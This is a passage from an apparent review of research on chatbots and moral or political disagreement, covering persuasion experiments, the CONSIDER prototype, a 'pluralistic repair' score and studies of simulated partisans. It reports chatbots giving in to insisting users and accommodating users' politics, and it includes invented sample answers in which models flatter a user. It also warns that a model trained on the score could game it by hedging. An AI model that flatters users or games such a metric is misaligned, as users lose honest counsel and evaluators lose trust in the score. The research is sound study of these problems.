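*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports a more durable change. In the first experiment, with 811 people, some participants talked to a chatbot that tried to move them toward the middle of a scale on American support for Ukraine. It reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and the effect was still statistically significant a month later. However, Walter had told the control chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, so part of the difference may come from the control. In a second experiment, on immigration, a chatbot, paid human persuaders and a plain list of arguments each reduced polarization by roughly 10 points, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than who or what delivered them.

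### An opponent built from the user's values

Moving people to the middle is a doubtful aim when no middle position fits either side's principles. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about such disputes, including those over abortion or a particular war. These disagreements persist even when conditions for dialogue are good, they touch people's identities, and they often extend to what counts as evidence. Following Mill, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want people to understand such a disagreement better, whether or not anyone changes their mind.

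Their prototype, CONSIDER, works in five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. A language model asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to correct.
3. A separate model uses the summary to write an opposing value profile, with its own core values, firm commitments and main reason for rejecting the user's view.
4. Another model argues from that profile and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which value should come first.
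5. Further models analyze the conversation, listing points of agreement and disagreement and rating how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

CONSIDER uses a person's values to choose which objections they should hear. A Catholic who opposes assisted dying because they believe life is sacred would need a different opponent from a disability activist who fears pressure on patients. A standard list of arguments for assisted dying might answer neither. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues write the opposing profile before the argument starts so that the opponent won't drift toward the user's position, as GPT-4o did in Jiang and colleagues' debates.

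Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps ordinary users. In their discussion, the experts raised the risks that some users might treat the conversation as a contest to win or come out more convinced than before, and that the models might draw their opposing views from a narrow range of moral outlooks. The most serious risk for moral discourse is what Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call displacement. Users may prefer an opponent that is always available and never takes offense to an argument with a brother. The researchers present CONSIDER as preparation for such arguments, but its design doesn't require users to go on and have them.

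### Keeping a disagreement open under pressure

People would have to seek out a tool like CONSIDER, but *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) proposes a way for ordinary chatbots to handle disagreement better. Under this approach, called pluralistic repair, a model should mark the limits of any perspective it presents when values are in dispute, and point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence. It should change its position only for a reason, such as a new argument, and not because the user insists.

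They turn this into a score for how a model responds each time a user pushes back without offering a new argument. In slightly simplified notation, with $n$ such moments in a conversation:

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t\,G_t\,R_t$$

$S_t$ is 1 if the response states the limits of its perspective and 0 otherwise. $G_t$ is 1 if the response names the conflict and 0 otherwise. $R_t$ is 1 if the model holds its position and explains why, or changes it for a good reason that it states. $R_t$ is 0 if the model simply gives in, and mixed cases score between 0 and 1. The terms are multiplied, so a response scores 0 if any one of them is 0. A model that does everything right the first time a user pushes but gives in the second time scores 0.5.

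Vishwarupe and colleagues ran 198 short conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of the same conversations with GPT-4o. In each, the user made a contestable claim and then insisted on it. Claude moved toward the user's position in 73 percent of its conversations and scored 0.21 on average, while GPT-4o did so in 81 percent and scored 0.14. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models.

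Claude scored highest, at 0.34, on disputes about checkable facts and lowest, at 0.14, on personal relationships. This fits the simplified version of Egorov and Sonin's model, in which an adviser that wants to please has little to stop it from doing so when a question has no agreed answer. But the researchers wrote the conversations as a stress test, so the percentages do not measure how often models give in during ordinary use.

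The score also depends on what counts as a good reason. The human coders could count a change of position as principled only if they quoted a specific reason from the model's response. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that this standard comes naturally to academics and may lead coders to count deference to oral or Indigenous traditions, or to lived experience, as giving in. Each community could use its own standard, but then a model that passed in one might fail in another.

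### One question answered three ways

Suppose a Catholic woman's dying father has arranged an assisted death, which is legal where they live, and has asked her to be with him. She tells a chatbot that she thinks assisted death is wrong and asks whether she should stay away. After it answers, she adds that she has prayed about it and just wants to hear that she is right. The answers below are invented.

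| | First answer | After she insists |
|---|---|---|
| Model that mirrors her | You should stay away. Life is a gift from God, and being there would mean approving of something gravely wrong. | Yes, you are right. You can love him without taking part. |
| Standard chatbot | This is a very personal decision. Some people want to support a parent's choice, while others feel that their conscience forbids it. A counselor or priest may be able to help. | You have clearly thought hard about this, and staying away sounds right for you. |
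| Model following pluralistic repair | Catholic teaching rejects assisted death, but Catholics disagree about whether staying with him would mean approving of it. Your duty not to take part may conflict with your duty not to abandon him. He may also think that the choice is his and that he is asking only for company. Have you asked him what your being there would mean to him? | From a Catholic standpoint, you have serious reasons to stay away. But he may still feel abandoned, and being certain doesn't settle that. If he had told you that he was having doubts, my answer might change. |

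The mirroring model gives advice that a sincere Catholic could defend, but it leaves out her father's reasons. The standard chatbot mentions both sides in terms so general that she could have written them herself, then agrees with her when she insists. The model following pluralistic repair starts from her values, points out a conflict within them, and adds a reason her father might give. It also gives her a question to ask him. A secular daughter would need an answer that started from different values, but it could still include the religious objection. A single answer can therefore be personal and include an opposing reason.

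Standard chatbots differ from one another, so their row in the table shows only one possibility. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity and then asked several chatbots the same question. OpenAI's GPT consistently accommodated users' politics, while Google's Gemma almost always refused to take a position. Claude refused to take a position with most users, and Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

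Companies could also imitate pluralistic repair without achieving much. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn against training models directly on their score, because a model could learn to add "some say this, others say that" to every answer, or to reject good arguments to look principled.

### Whether the opponent is a stereotype

A simulated opponent might teach people a caricature of the other side, because language models exaggerate when they imitate partisans. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) gave models personas based on real respondents to an American election survey. The gap between the personas' feelings toward the two parties was 15 degrees wider than the respondents' own. Every simulated Democrat and Republican described the other side as hypocritical, selfish and mean.

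Much of this came from how the researchers wrote the personas. When they removed the lists of people and groups that each persona loved or hated, the gap in feelings matched the one in the survey. The insults continued until they also removed the persona's party. Removing the lists also brought the number of ties between parties on a simulated platform much closer to that on real Twitter. The near-total separation in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation may therefore be partly due to how they described their users.

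More detail about a person can make a model's imitation of them more exaggerated. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 1,186 real X users. When a model saw a user's past posts instead of just a political label, its replies matched the user's politics more consistently but also became more extreme and more toxic. The models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. CONSIDER's detailed opposing profiles could have the same problem.

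In the one experiment that tested this, the exaggeration did less harm than one might expect. Lira Luttges and colleagues had 500 people guess the other party's attitudes toward environmentally friendly products, talk to a simulated opponent for ten minutes and guess again. The simulated Republican was less supportive of these products than real Republicans, averaging 3.08 on a five-point scale compared with 3.73. But Democrats had guessed that Republicans opposed such products, so talking to even this distorted version made their guesses more accurate. Their guesses improved more than Republicans' did.

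Republicans' guesses also became more accurate, although the simulated Democrat was further from real Democrats than Republicans' average guess had been. Perhaps individual Republicans had been wrong in both directions, and their errors canceled out in the average. This study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice.

An opponent who defies the stereotype can mislead people too. In Kim and colleagues' study, an opponent who agreed with participants made them think the other party was about 11 points closer to their own view. The researchers assigned that agreement at random, regardless of how many real party members shared it, and did not check whether the new belief was more accurate. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest matching simulated opponents to survey data. This would help opponents reflect how many people hold a view, but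 surveys contain much less about why people hold it, and a moral argument depends on those reasons.

### Whether people would leave it on

The lower satisfaction in Kim and colleagues' study suggests that many people would turn such a feature off, and participants in earlier experiments preferred agreeable chatbots. In another of their studies, Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this reluctance by giving 608 people repeated choices between a three-minute talk about immigration with a political opponent and various lengths of time thinking about their own death. On average, people considered the talk as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death if the opponent was human, and 5.06 minutes if it was a chatbot. Even with a chatbot, people are unlikely to seek out a talk they dislike that much.

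Other results are more encouraging. Good listening made people willing to return to a chatbot that had argued against their most extreme opinion, which was the largest effect Hruschka and Appel found. Walter's participants enjoyed talking to the persuasive chatbot more than talking to a human persuader or reading the same arguments. According to *Designed to Agree*, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, and respondents wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. But people may not choose what they say they want, especially when they are upset.

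None of these experiments measured how long people would keep the disagreement feature on if they could turn it off. Participants knew the conversation would end within minutes, and many had signed up for paid studies. The people who would turn the feature off first may also be those who hear the fewest opposing reasons elsewhere.

A sentence or two of disagreement within an ordinary answer might stay in use longer than a separate debating mode. Russo and colleagues' participants found answers that combined several moral outlooks about as useful as ordinary ones. The Catholic daughter might never open an app that argued with her, but she might read one line about how her father sees his request. Researchers have not yet tested whether people would keep reading such lines after several months.
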